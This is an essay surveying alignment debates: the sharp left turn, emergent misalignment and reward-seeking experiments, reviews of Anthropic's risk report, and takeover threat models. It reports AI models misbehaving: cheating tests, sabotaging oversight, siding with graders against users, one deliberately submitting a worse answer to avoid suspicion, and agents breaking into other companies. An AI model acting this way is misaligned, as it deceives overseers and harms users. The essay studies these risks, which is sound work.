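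Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and offers a different analogy. A demigod called Ev designs the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants people to pass on their genes. She gives them a liking for sugar, an aversion to pain and some curiosity, tests the design in prehistoric Africa, and finds that it works. When she returns today, people are eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. People still have the drives she designed, but they have changed their surroundings so much that those drives now lead to behaviour she never expected.

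Developers who choose an AI's reward are in Ev's position, except that they can watch more closely. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace have argued that the human case turned out tolerably well, since people haven't gone extinct and most still want children. Byrnes replies that this depends on what Ev was hoping for, and that she would be surprised either way. His conclusion is weaker than Soares's, because a surprise need not be a disaster, but it holds up better against Pope's objections.

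### The claim that alignment generalizes further

Beren Millidge argued the reverse of Soares's claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His main reason is that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the component that scores answers is often a small addition to a much larger model. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they are good at getting it. A system can also be cautious about values by simply treating any outcome it is unsure of as bad, but there is no equally simple rule for acting well under uncertainty.

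Millidge adds that language models pick up a good understanding of human values from ordinary text, because people write about their values all the time. If so, an AI's judgement could develop well ahead of its abilities. Byrnes says, for example, that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one.

Most of this concerns what an AI knows, whereas Soares worries about what it pursues. An AI could predict human approval perfectly and use that knowledge to manipulate people. Its understanding of values would then be one more capability. Millidge's argument makes it much less plausible that a powerful AI would ruin the world through misunderstanding, but he is less sure about motives. He says he doesn't fully understand how training instils values in the habitual, unplanned part of a system's behaviour, and he warns that a strong model may find and exploit flaws in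 a weaker model that scores it.

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two camps by asking how autonomously the AI learns. He describes discovery as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them. While people take part in every round, they can form an opinion about each new option, and preferences that extend beyond present abilities really help. If an AI runs the loop alone for a long time, it will come across options and concepts that nobody considered when training it, with only its own motives to guide its response.

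He leans pessimistic, partly because he expects people to drop out of the loop and partly because he doubts that even an obedient AI would be enough for a good future. He also thinks the change would probably be gradual, taking perhaps a couple of years rather than a single training run.

Byrnes thought the models available when he wrote could not yet run this loop to any significant degree. One sign, he noted, was that AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself, though he joked that this might already be out of date. AI has since solved some long-standing open problems in mathematics. But software can check mathematical proofs with near-perfect reliability, so it was reasonable to expect success there first. Progress in fields without such a checker, such as military strategy and moral philosophy, would be better evidence that the transition he has in mind is under way.

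Byrnes's position is the most useful in this debate because it turns an argument about analogies into a question about how people deploy AI. It also implies that good behaviour under close supervision, which is most of what anyone has observed, is weak evidence of how AI will behave when it works unsupervised for long periods.

### Do skills have to be bought one at a time?

Soares's first step can be checked against current systems. The eighth point of *AGI Ruin* is that methods good at solving the problems people want solved will readily carry over to problems people would rather leave unsolved, much as any program that can drive a red car can drive a blue one. In spring 2026, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong revisited the list and judged this point wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of automatically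 scored practice tasks, each bought for a particular kind of work. The skills they train improve much faster than the rest. The reviewer asked why, if gains spread freely, a company wouldn't train mostly on mathematics, where problems are cheap to produce, and gain programming and legal skills without paying to train them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that Yudkowsky had never denied that narrow skill is possible, since chess programs obviously exist. He said Yudkowsky's claim was that an AI capable of really useful work, such as solving alignment, would also be good at things nobody wants it to be good at. Habryka thought that a model trained only on mathematics would overfit, learning the quirks of its practice problems, and would soon stop improving even at mathematics. He said companies buy varied training environments because variety produces general ability, and pointed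 out that models trained to be better at software engineering have also become better at legal work.

A third participant mostly sided with the reviewer. This person had thought that reinforcement learning might generalize as easily as early instruction-following training had, and moved toward slightly longer timelines when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models showed that it didn't. The participant thought that a company that wants a model to be better at mathematics today should buy more mathematics environments. Habryka agreed on this point, but his argument was about differences between successive generations of models, which tend to show up across many tasks at once.

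The spending is consistent with both views, since a company would buy hundreds of environments whether each skill had to be trained separately or variety produced general skill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the second view. Early language models began to generalize only when developers trained them on a broad range of internet text, and Amodei expects the same of reinforcement learning as the number of tasks grows. It would be more useful to know how much of the gain from software training carries over to unrelated work. The companies have probably measured this, but participants in the thread had no figures.

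AI skills currently spread between domains, but unevenly, and they spread furthest where answers are easy to check. This counts against the suddenness of the predicted "sharp left turn", since no model has yet become broadly superhuman in one step after training on a few domains. Whether it helps alignment is less clear. Habryka thinks AI could automate much of AI research through checkable tasks, but that the conceptual work needed to align a superintelligence is hard to check and therefore hard to train AI to do. Another participant disagreed, citing published cases of automated safety research that looked stronger than any comparable automated capabilities research. Habryka did not consider those cases central to the problem.

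### Experiments on how behaviour spreads

There are experiments on the other half of the prediction, which concerns behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the best known. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which means training a finished model a little further, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, a spread known as emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

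The result supports Soares's fear that a model's apparent values are fragile, because a small amount of bad training in one area damaged behaviour in many others. The other camp can use it too, because it shows that dispositions can spread widely, and a good one might spread in the same way.

Developers have little reason to train a model on insecure code, but models can learn to cheat in ordinary training, which makes cheating more worrying. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 synthetic coding answers that passed tests dishonestly, for instance by skipping the test or writing the expected answer into the code. The model became more deceptive on other tasks. In a separate experiment with o3-mini, training that encouraged cheating also made the model more willing to sabotage human oversight.

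One proposed remedy is to teach a model beforehand that cheating on such tests is compatible with being well behaved, so that it won't conclude that it is a bad character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents with that message, then giving it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating. Misalignment still spread. This supports the pessimists' view, since the documents did not control what the model learned from cheating.

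Researchers disagree about why the spread happens. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model already contains something like a bad character before fine-tuning. Broad misalignment did not develop when the researchers blocked the corresponding pattern in the model's internal activity during fine-tuning, and it appeared when they injected the pattern into an untouched model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches wholesale to an evil character. Using 822 prompts and 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured how close each prompt was to the harmful training data inside the original model. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect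 inverse relation). Rewriting the same content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

If Li and colleagues are right, developers could predict before training where bad behaviour will spread, which is encouraging. But if good behaviour also fades with distance from the training data, it will be weakest in unfamiliar situations, and a sharp left turn would produce many of those.

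These measurements need careful interpretation. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment, but Rao and Gong's team found that most of this apparent recovery disappeared when they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in quite different ways.

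The most direct support for the optimists comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, theirs did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gain on a representative subset of the evaluations, so the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded.

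They also trained a model using only conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, a big improvement but still a poor score. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. A general alignment score fell by 0.36 in a model that had not gone through the reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in one trained on the beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had this protective effect, since the comparison model had none.

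*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, also from OpenAI and published in March 2026, provides contrary evidence in the form of a negative result. Researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, trained a second on documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the models ranked as expected. In ordinary chat the good and bad documents had similar effects overall, and when the models worked as agents their average scores did not differ significantly.

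So the effect of the good stories faded in settings unlike the training material, much as Soares would expect, but the effect of the bad ones faded too. Scores on all but one of the chat evaluations also rose during the reinforcement learning, whereas they would have fallen if better reasoning were eroding good behaviour. However, a model that had become better at recognising tests could produce the same rise. Rewarding good conduct seems to work better than having a model read about it, though the two OpenAI experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

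These experiments count against a strong form of the belief, in which good behaviour stays limited to situations like the training examples while skills generalize far beyond them. They don't test the case Soares and Byrnes worry about most, because the models had not spent long periods discovering new options for themselves. Anyone who is nearly certain that alignment will fail in that case, or confident that it will hold, has to rely mainly on theoretical argument.

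### Breadth without speed, and speed without breadth

The sharp left turn is easy to confuse with fast takeoff. Soares has in mind intelligence general enough to be dangerous, however it comes about. He says he is not talking about AI that improves its own design, and points out that humans surpassed the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

Capabilities could spread widely but slowly. Over twenty years, AI might move from programming to biology, then to business and politics, with its motives fitting each new field a little worse than the last. That would be a left turn without a fast takeoff, and developers would have years to notice the misfit if it were visible. Capabilities could also grow quickly but narrowly. AI might become superhuman at writing software within months but stay mediocre at persuasion or military planning. A high value of r in the growth model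 would make progress fast, but we couldn't infer from it whether a model's motives would still fit as it moved into new fields.

Some people hold these beliefs separately. Pope, for example, thinks a fast takeoff is plausible but rejects the sharp left turn, and he expects alignment to generalize pretty well even if capabilities jump.

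## The claim that current alignment methods will not be enough

Pope expects today's alignment methods to keep working after a jump in capability, while Soares expects them to fail. People also disagree about how good the methods are without any jump. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, divides the field into those who trust prosaic methods and would fix problems as they turn up in each new model, the way engineers usually do, and those who want theory first. The second group doesn't trust a fix until somebody can explain why it works, because a patch that works on one model may fail on a smarter one.

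Yudkowsky clearly wants theory first, but Christiano is harder to place. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error, but admits that no current plan is particularly likely to work without much iteration, and that a clearer plan in advance would be better if the problem is severe and arrives quickly. Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view of Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He thinks it is great if the company's approaches can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what those approaches can handle.

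### Behaviour and the goals behind it

Training scores only what a model does, so models with different goals can get the same scores. Yudkowsky goes further in *AGI Ruin*, arguing that even a perfect scoring rule would not help, because the first systems that training finds will score well without having the rule as their goal.

Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that above some level of ability a very wide range of motives would produce good scores, since a system with almost any goal can keep its influence by scoring well. But he thinks Yudkowsky relies too heavily on natural selection, which nobody directed, and he prefers to compare training with animal breeding. If people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks the descendants would quite likely have both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans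 kept running the programme, he thinks it would plausibly keep working until the descendants' abilities were far beyond those of present humans.

The comparison is speculative, and breeders also select on behaviour, so it doesn't show that the inner goals would be right. But it suggests that selecting on behaviour could work for a long time before the difference became dangerous.

Until recently, there was little evidence on this question beyond arguments of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish two motives that look identical in ordinary training. A model might do what its developers intend, or it might be a "reward-seeker" that does whatever it believes its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, will reward.

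Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic documents to change what each believed about its grader. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers ran this experiment on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training.

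| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on its beliefs about the grader, and it often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning. A second experiment used harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, on average across 14 coding evaluations. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the late model was not simply more suggestible.

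Reward-seeking could also be hard to train out. The standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong target is to add training cases in which the wrong target and the right one lead to different behaviour. But a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will pass the new cases too, so training will have no bad behaviour to penalise.

These results come from one model without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This failed replication is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking, but it was small and doesn't overturn the original study. Olmo's training may also have been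 too light to produce the effect.

### How unrewarded traits spread

Why would training on coding and mathematics make a model care about its grader? *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows an answer from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its simplest form, where each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to the reward w it earns, the average level of a trait z changes by

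change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ average w.

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to earn more reward, even if the trait doesn't appear in the reward rule.

Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 50% of the others. After one round of selection for success, grader-thinking makes up 0.12 ÷ 0.52 of attempts, or 23%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 61% after ten rounds, although nobody rewarded it directly. Real training is messier, but the effect also appears in a toy version with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, where the reward depended on a hidden quality of the action. Traits that correlated positively with that quality became more common, and traits that correlated negatively became rarer.

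Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more detailed framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. If a developer replaces one kind of task with a hundred, a trick that helps on only one kind gets a hundredth of the practice, while guessing what the grader will reward helps on all of them.

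That prediction is awkward for AI companies, which buy varied training environments in the hope of producing general ability. But variety by itself doesn't favour the bad motive over the good one, because doing what the developers intend also works in every environment, as long as the graders reward it. Which motive training favours depends a lot on how often the graders are wrong, and in which direction.

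This work also blurs Kosoy's division, because it is the kind of theory that could explain why a fix works, but it is about the methods developers already use.

### Pointing a system at the world

Even if developers could give a system a lasting goal, Yudkowsky doubts that they could choose what the goal is about. Training works through inputs and rewards, and he says there is no known way to use those to make a system care about particular things in the outside world. In his example of a webcam, no rule about the picture guarantees that people are safe whenever the picture satisfies the rule. A powerful system that wanted only the right picture, or a high reward, could get it by taking control of the camera or the reward button and making sure nobody ever took them back.

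He allows that a system might come to care about the world by accident, as humans did. His critics draw a stronger conclusion from the human case. Children reliably grow up to care about people and dogs, although their genes supply only fairly crude rewards. That shows a mind can predictably form values about things outside itself, but it doesn't show that an engineer could choose which things it values.

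A participant in the 2026 LessWrong discussion of *AGI Ruin* noted that, in ordinary use, current models delete failing tests less often than earlier models did. The participant took this as evidence that developers have some power to move a model from pursuing apparent success toward pursuing real success. Others replied that nobody can tell whether the newer models aim for working code or just for subtler signs of it, and that today's models still often pursue apparent success. The o3 results favour these replies, at least for models that have had no safety training.

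Christiano concedes that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimize as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter along with the AI it scores. Yudkowsky's argument is strong against plans to have a superintelligence maximize a fixed reward function, but it counts against Christiano's plan only if the reward function falls behind the AI.

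### Judges who know less than the system

There are two reasons to expect current alignment methods to fall short. The first is that human raters make systematic errors, and a model that learns to predict their ratings learns those errors too. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, the model will learn to sound confident when it is wrong. The second is that an AI will sooner or later produce work that people can't follow. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. He argues that an AI whose plans people can check completely must be much weaker than humans in the field those plans concern.

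Christiano thinks this is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every area of research and development it is much easier to check work than to produce it. The 2026 reviewer gave the example of software security. Current models were much better at it than the reviewer, but the reviewer could have understood basically everything they did if given an explanation. The models were better mainly because they could read everything, try dozens of cases and never get tired.

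This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's claim as he states it, since an AI can evidently be very useful while its work remains checkable. It is less reassuring about deception, which is what Yudkowsky has in mind, because a flaw that a skilled designer has hidden is harder to find than an honest mistake.

The usual prosaic answer is to help the judges. People could use AI systems they already trust to look for flaws in the work of a slightly stronger one, then use that system to supervise the next. The reviewer points out that alignment methods only have to carry over from one model to the next, so the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Christiano similarly sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require methods to transfer from low intelligence to high in one big step.

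Small steps make the problem easier if each step reveals its failures. A participant in the same discussion objected that the danger may not increase gradually with capability. A developer's methods could look fine on several models and then fail on the first one able to hide its intentions, even if that model was only slightly smarter than the last. The plan therefore relies on tests that a model can't recognize as tests.

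### Good behaviour on the test

A system that understands its situation can choose what its developers observe. Yudkowsky concludes that developers cannot use behaviour to settle any question on which the AI might want to deceive them, including how much it understands.

Some current models already show parts of this. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which its model Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose between a user's preferred coding style and a grader's. It took the contrast for a test and wrote what the user wanted. The researchers chose that transcript by hand, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

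Tests still catch a lot of bad behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A model that always behaved well for evaluators would not have done this, but catching some bad behaviour can't show how much the tests miss.

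Christiano answers that researchers can study deception before it appears, by building weaker models that deceive their trainers and seeing which methods expose them. If they solve that problem, they can go on to the ones that deception would have hidden. Højmark and colleagues did a modest version of this. They used fine-tuning to give the model the belief about the grader instead of stating it in the prompt, which makes the test harder to recognise.

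Developers can also study a model's internals. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers blocked an internal pattern linked to a bad character, and the misalignment did not spread. This shows control over one inner property, but it is far from the general method that Yudkowsky says is missing. He also warns that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses. The 2026 reviewer thinks the leading companies understand this risk. Christiano calls Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about the whole field of interpretability, the study of models' internals, but also says that it is hard and that many people are too optimistic about it.

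For now, outsiders can't judge how well current alignment methods work. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

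### Anthropic's safety case and METR's review

The most detailed public attempt to show that current methods are good enough is a 186-page assessment that Anthropic published of its own models in August 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment will do little expected harm, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. The evidence for the last claim includes experience with earlier models, an alignment assessment, and adversarially designed training processes. If such misalignment exists anyway, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that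 its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk in July had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

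The review was fairly lightweight. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. It is still about the closest thing to an outside verdict on prosaic alignment at a leading company, and the verdict is unfavorable. If models are safe mostly because they can't do enough damage, they will become less safe as they become more capable, unless the alignment work improves too.

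That may already be happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research and development.

None of this shows that current methods will fail on a superintelligence. METR found that the evidence could not rule out misalignment, which is weaker than finding misalignment. The pessimists' belief also requires that the gap will still be open when it matters.

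### What AI could do for alignment

The best reason to doubt that belief is that AI may help improve alignment methods. In 2022 Christiano predicted that AI systems would become useful for alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous. He thought that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up work on alignment. He expected them to contribute at first by suggesting ideas, noticing problems with those ideas and proposing changes.

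Some of that has happened. The LessWrong discussion cited two automated safety projects. One discovered record-setting algorithms for attacking language models, which developers can use to find weaknesses. The other studied weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, a small-scale version of the problem humans face in judging models more capable than they are. The participant who cited the projects argued that more such results are likely because these experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities research, so an automated researcher can make many more attempts on the same budget.

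Some training results are also encouraging. In the OpenAI experiment, rewarding beneficial traits improved behaviour on many tests outside the training data, and *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) partially replicates this. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, using their own data and only 100 training steps. The trained model was also more resistant to prompts that pushed it to adopt a bad persona. The effect was much weaker on other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

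Faster alignment research doesn't help if capabilities research speeds up even more, and Christiano doesn't claim that AI assistance solves the problem. A reward-seeking AI would also be a poor alignment researcher in areas where people can't tell good work from bad, because it would produce whatever looked convincing. It could do much better at finding attacks or catching other models that cheat, where people can check the results. Automation will therefore probably help the prosaic camp first. The theory that Yudkowsky wants is harder to check, and may be among the last work that people can safely hand over to AI.

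### Difficulty, timing and tractability

"Current methods will not be enough" can mean that alignment is hard overall, that nobody will solve it in time, or that extra effort on it achieves little. People often conflate these claims, but the best-known participants in the debate hold quite different combinations of them.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment can be solved, but he expects that people won't solve it in the time they have. He thinks they could if they had a century and unlimited retries. He has also said that if a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of such an idea is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. It works much better in deep neural networks than the more complicated functions researchers used for decades before they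 found it. Separately, he thinks that more effort of the present kind would do little good, and that a billion dollars would buy the field mostly noise.

Soares is just as pessimistic about timing, but he blames neglect more than difficulty. If he is right, the first few hundred good people to work on the neglected part might achieve a lot.

Christiano thinks nobody knows how hard alignment is. Society has spent very little effort on it, and he considers MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that would let people shut it down only weak evidence that no such AI can exist. He says people may well fail even if alignment turns out to be easy. But he objects to Yudkowsky's inference that if a technique doesn't solve the problem at once, research on it won't help. Future researchers can choose the details, so showing that a line of work is hopeless would require ruling out every version they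 might try.

A small calculation shows how difficulty and tractability come apart. Suppose an extra research programme would double the odds of success. If the chance of success was 1%, it rises to about 2%. If it was 50%, it rises to 67%, and if it was 99%, to 99.5%. The same work is worth 1, 17 or half a percentage point, depending on where things stood. So near-hopelessness does reduce what extra effort can achieve, and so does near-certain success. A problem can be very hard, with even odds of failure, and still be one where effort goes a long way. (Whether it goes further than the same effort on misuse or power concentration is a separate comparison.)

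METR's 2026 review gives some support to the claim about time, because a leading company could not show that its methods would catch a serious problem. The claim that extra effort achieves little looks weaker than it did in 2022, when reward-seeking was mostly a theoretical worry. Researchers can now measure reward-seeking, follow it through a training run and test explanations of why it grows, though they haven't shown that they can remove it.

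## The first critical try and the single decisive deployment

Researchers could keep improving today's alignment methods as long as they survived their mistakes, but Yudkowsky objects that one of those mistakes will be fatal. People use the usual slogan, that humanity gets only one try, to make three different claims.

The mildest claim is that AI will at some point be able to take over if it tries, and that nobody could undo an alignment failure after that. *AGI Ruin* gives examples of systems this capable, including one that can design molecular machines and pay somebody over the internet to put the ingredients together. A stronger claim is that nothing people learn from weaker systems will still apply at that point. A separate claim is that a single system or project will get there first, and that its actions will then decide everything.

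The mildest claim has wide support, including from Christiano in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Some critics don't accept it because they expect AI to take on control in waves, with chances to correct course throughout and no moment that counts as the first try. But a gradual process can also pass a point of no return, whether or not anyone notices it at the time.

Christiano denies that nothing carries over. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between that claim and the milder one, and expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and failures. Yudkowsky says he never made the stronger claim. *AGI Ruin* acknowledges that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) objects at length to his being misread. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) One of its examples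 is the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe that NASA lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The engineers had earlier probes to learn from, ground tests, and an excellent grasp of the physics, but these weren't enough to prevent the loss. The most likely cause is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months of flight, and exploded when the engine restarted.

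So hardly anyone claims that nothing carries over, but people disagree about whether enough will. Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, replied to *Irretrievability* that this is a question about quantities, which the essay's arguments can't determine for AI. That seems right, because stories about space probes show that careful people can fail on a first attempt, but not how often to expect it with AI.

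### Decisive strategic advantage and the pivotal act

For one system to decide everything, it or the people running it would need a decisive strategic advantage. *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence would soon have one over humanity. It describes such a system as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people, completing nearly 200 years of thought in a week. Physical experiments would slow the system down, but MIRI expects it to plan each test as carefully as engineers plan a space probe, and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow much faster experiments.

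This argument is about AI against humans, and it doesn't imply that any one AI has an advantage over the others. If several companies have systems of similar strength, each has its own nation of fast scientists, and none can overcome all opposition alone. For there to be a single winner, the leader must also pull away from its rivals. Fast progress makes that more likely, and theft or open publication makes it less likely.

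Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, distinguishes four cases. An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from other AI systems. A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by acting together. In two looser cases, many systems grab power without coordinating, over a short period or a long one. Carlsmith counts copies of a model that share a goal as one agent, so a company running a million copies of one system may have given a single agent a great deal of power.

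Carlsmith thinks people should try to avoid ever giving one AI a unilateral advantage, and that they plausibly could by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any single system. Collective kinds of advantage are harder to avoid because the obvious way to restrain one superintelligent AI is to use others. Each kind of advantage has its own first critical try.

Yudkowsky's strategy in 2022 assumed a single winner. He called for a "pivotal use" of aligned AI, usually known as a pivotal act, that would stop every rival in the short time before they caught up. His usual example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, though he used it only to indicate how much power such an act would take, not to recommend it. He also argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act. The deployment that saved the world would therefore also be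 the first critical try, and people would have to trust a system that could kill everyone not to do so.

This reasoning fails if there is no single winner. A project without a decisive lead can't stop all the others with one action, and it may not need to if many groups have aligned systems. Christiano thinks aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually, by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly, so no single act needs to be pivotal.

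A pivotal act also looks a lot like power concentration, since a small group would use AI to impose a decision on the whole world. Carlsmith doesn't want any group of humans to have a decisive strategic advantage either. MIRI's position no longer relies on one. *The Problem* argues that nobody would control a superintelligence made with anything like current methods, whoever built it first, and calls on governments to stop the race.

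### The dragon

The best argument about the first critical try took place in August 2025, in the comments under *The Problem*. The essay claims that once AI can do a task at all, it far surpasses people almost immediately. Greenblatt objected that this was false for chess, Go, mathematics and programming. A defender of the essay conceded that chess programs had taken about 40 years to go from roughly human strength to far beyond it, but thought the exaggeration did not weaken the main point.

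The essay says that developers must solve many problems on the first critical try, "with little time to iterate". Shlegeris cited this passage as one that depends on a fast takeoff. He argued that if AI systems about as capable as people existed for several years before superintelligence, people would have an unmistakable warning, systems they could study for signs of misalignment, and a large workforce for alignment research.

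Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem. In his analogy, a city raising a dragon can learn about it safely while it is small, but one day the dragon will be strong enough to defeat the army and burn the city down, and whatever the city learned from the small dragon has to work on the large one the first time. This is true even if the dragon takes ten years to mature instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with a hundred owners, all growing at different rates. At some point the dragons together become able to destroy the city, and all the city's evidence comes from before that point.

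Shlegeris agreed that nobody can avoid all risk here. But Yudkowsky wanted to show that the lessons would probably fail, and a difference between two situations isn't enough to show that. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky would have to say what relevant difference would make the lessons fail.

Shlegeris then distinguished the level of ability at which AI built with current methods may start wanting to take over from the level at which it becomes able to. If AI starts wanting to take over long after it has become much better than people at everything, people will have had very capable help that wasn't plotting against them. If it starts wanting to long before then, they can catch weak systems plotting and test remedies. A dragon breeder in that position would have a good chance of finding a safe breed. The danger is greatest when the two thresholds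 are close together, and fast progress makes this more likely.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that misbehaviour comes early. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies and the Claude model that handed in a worse answer to avoid suspicion were nowhere near able to take over the world. Researchers can therefore study misbehaviour in weaker models, but another participant in the thread pointed out that a remedy that works on a weak schemer still has to work on a strong one.

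### Six changes that nobody saw coming

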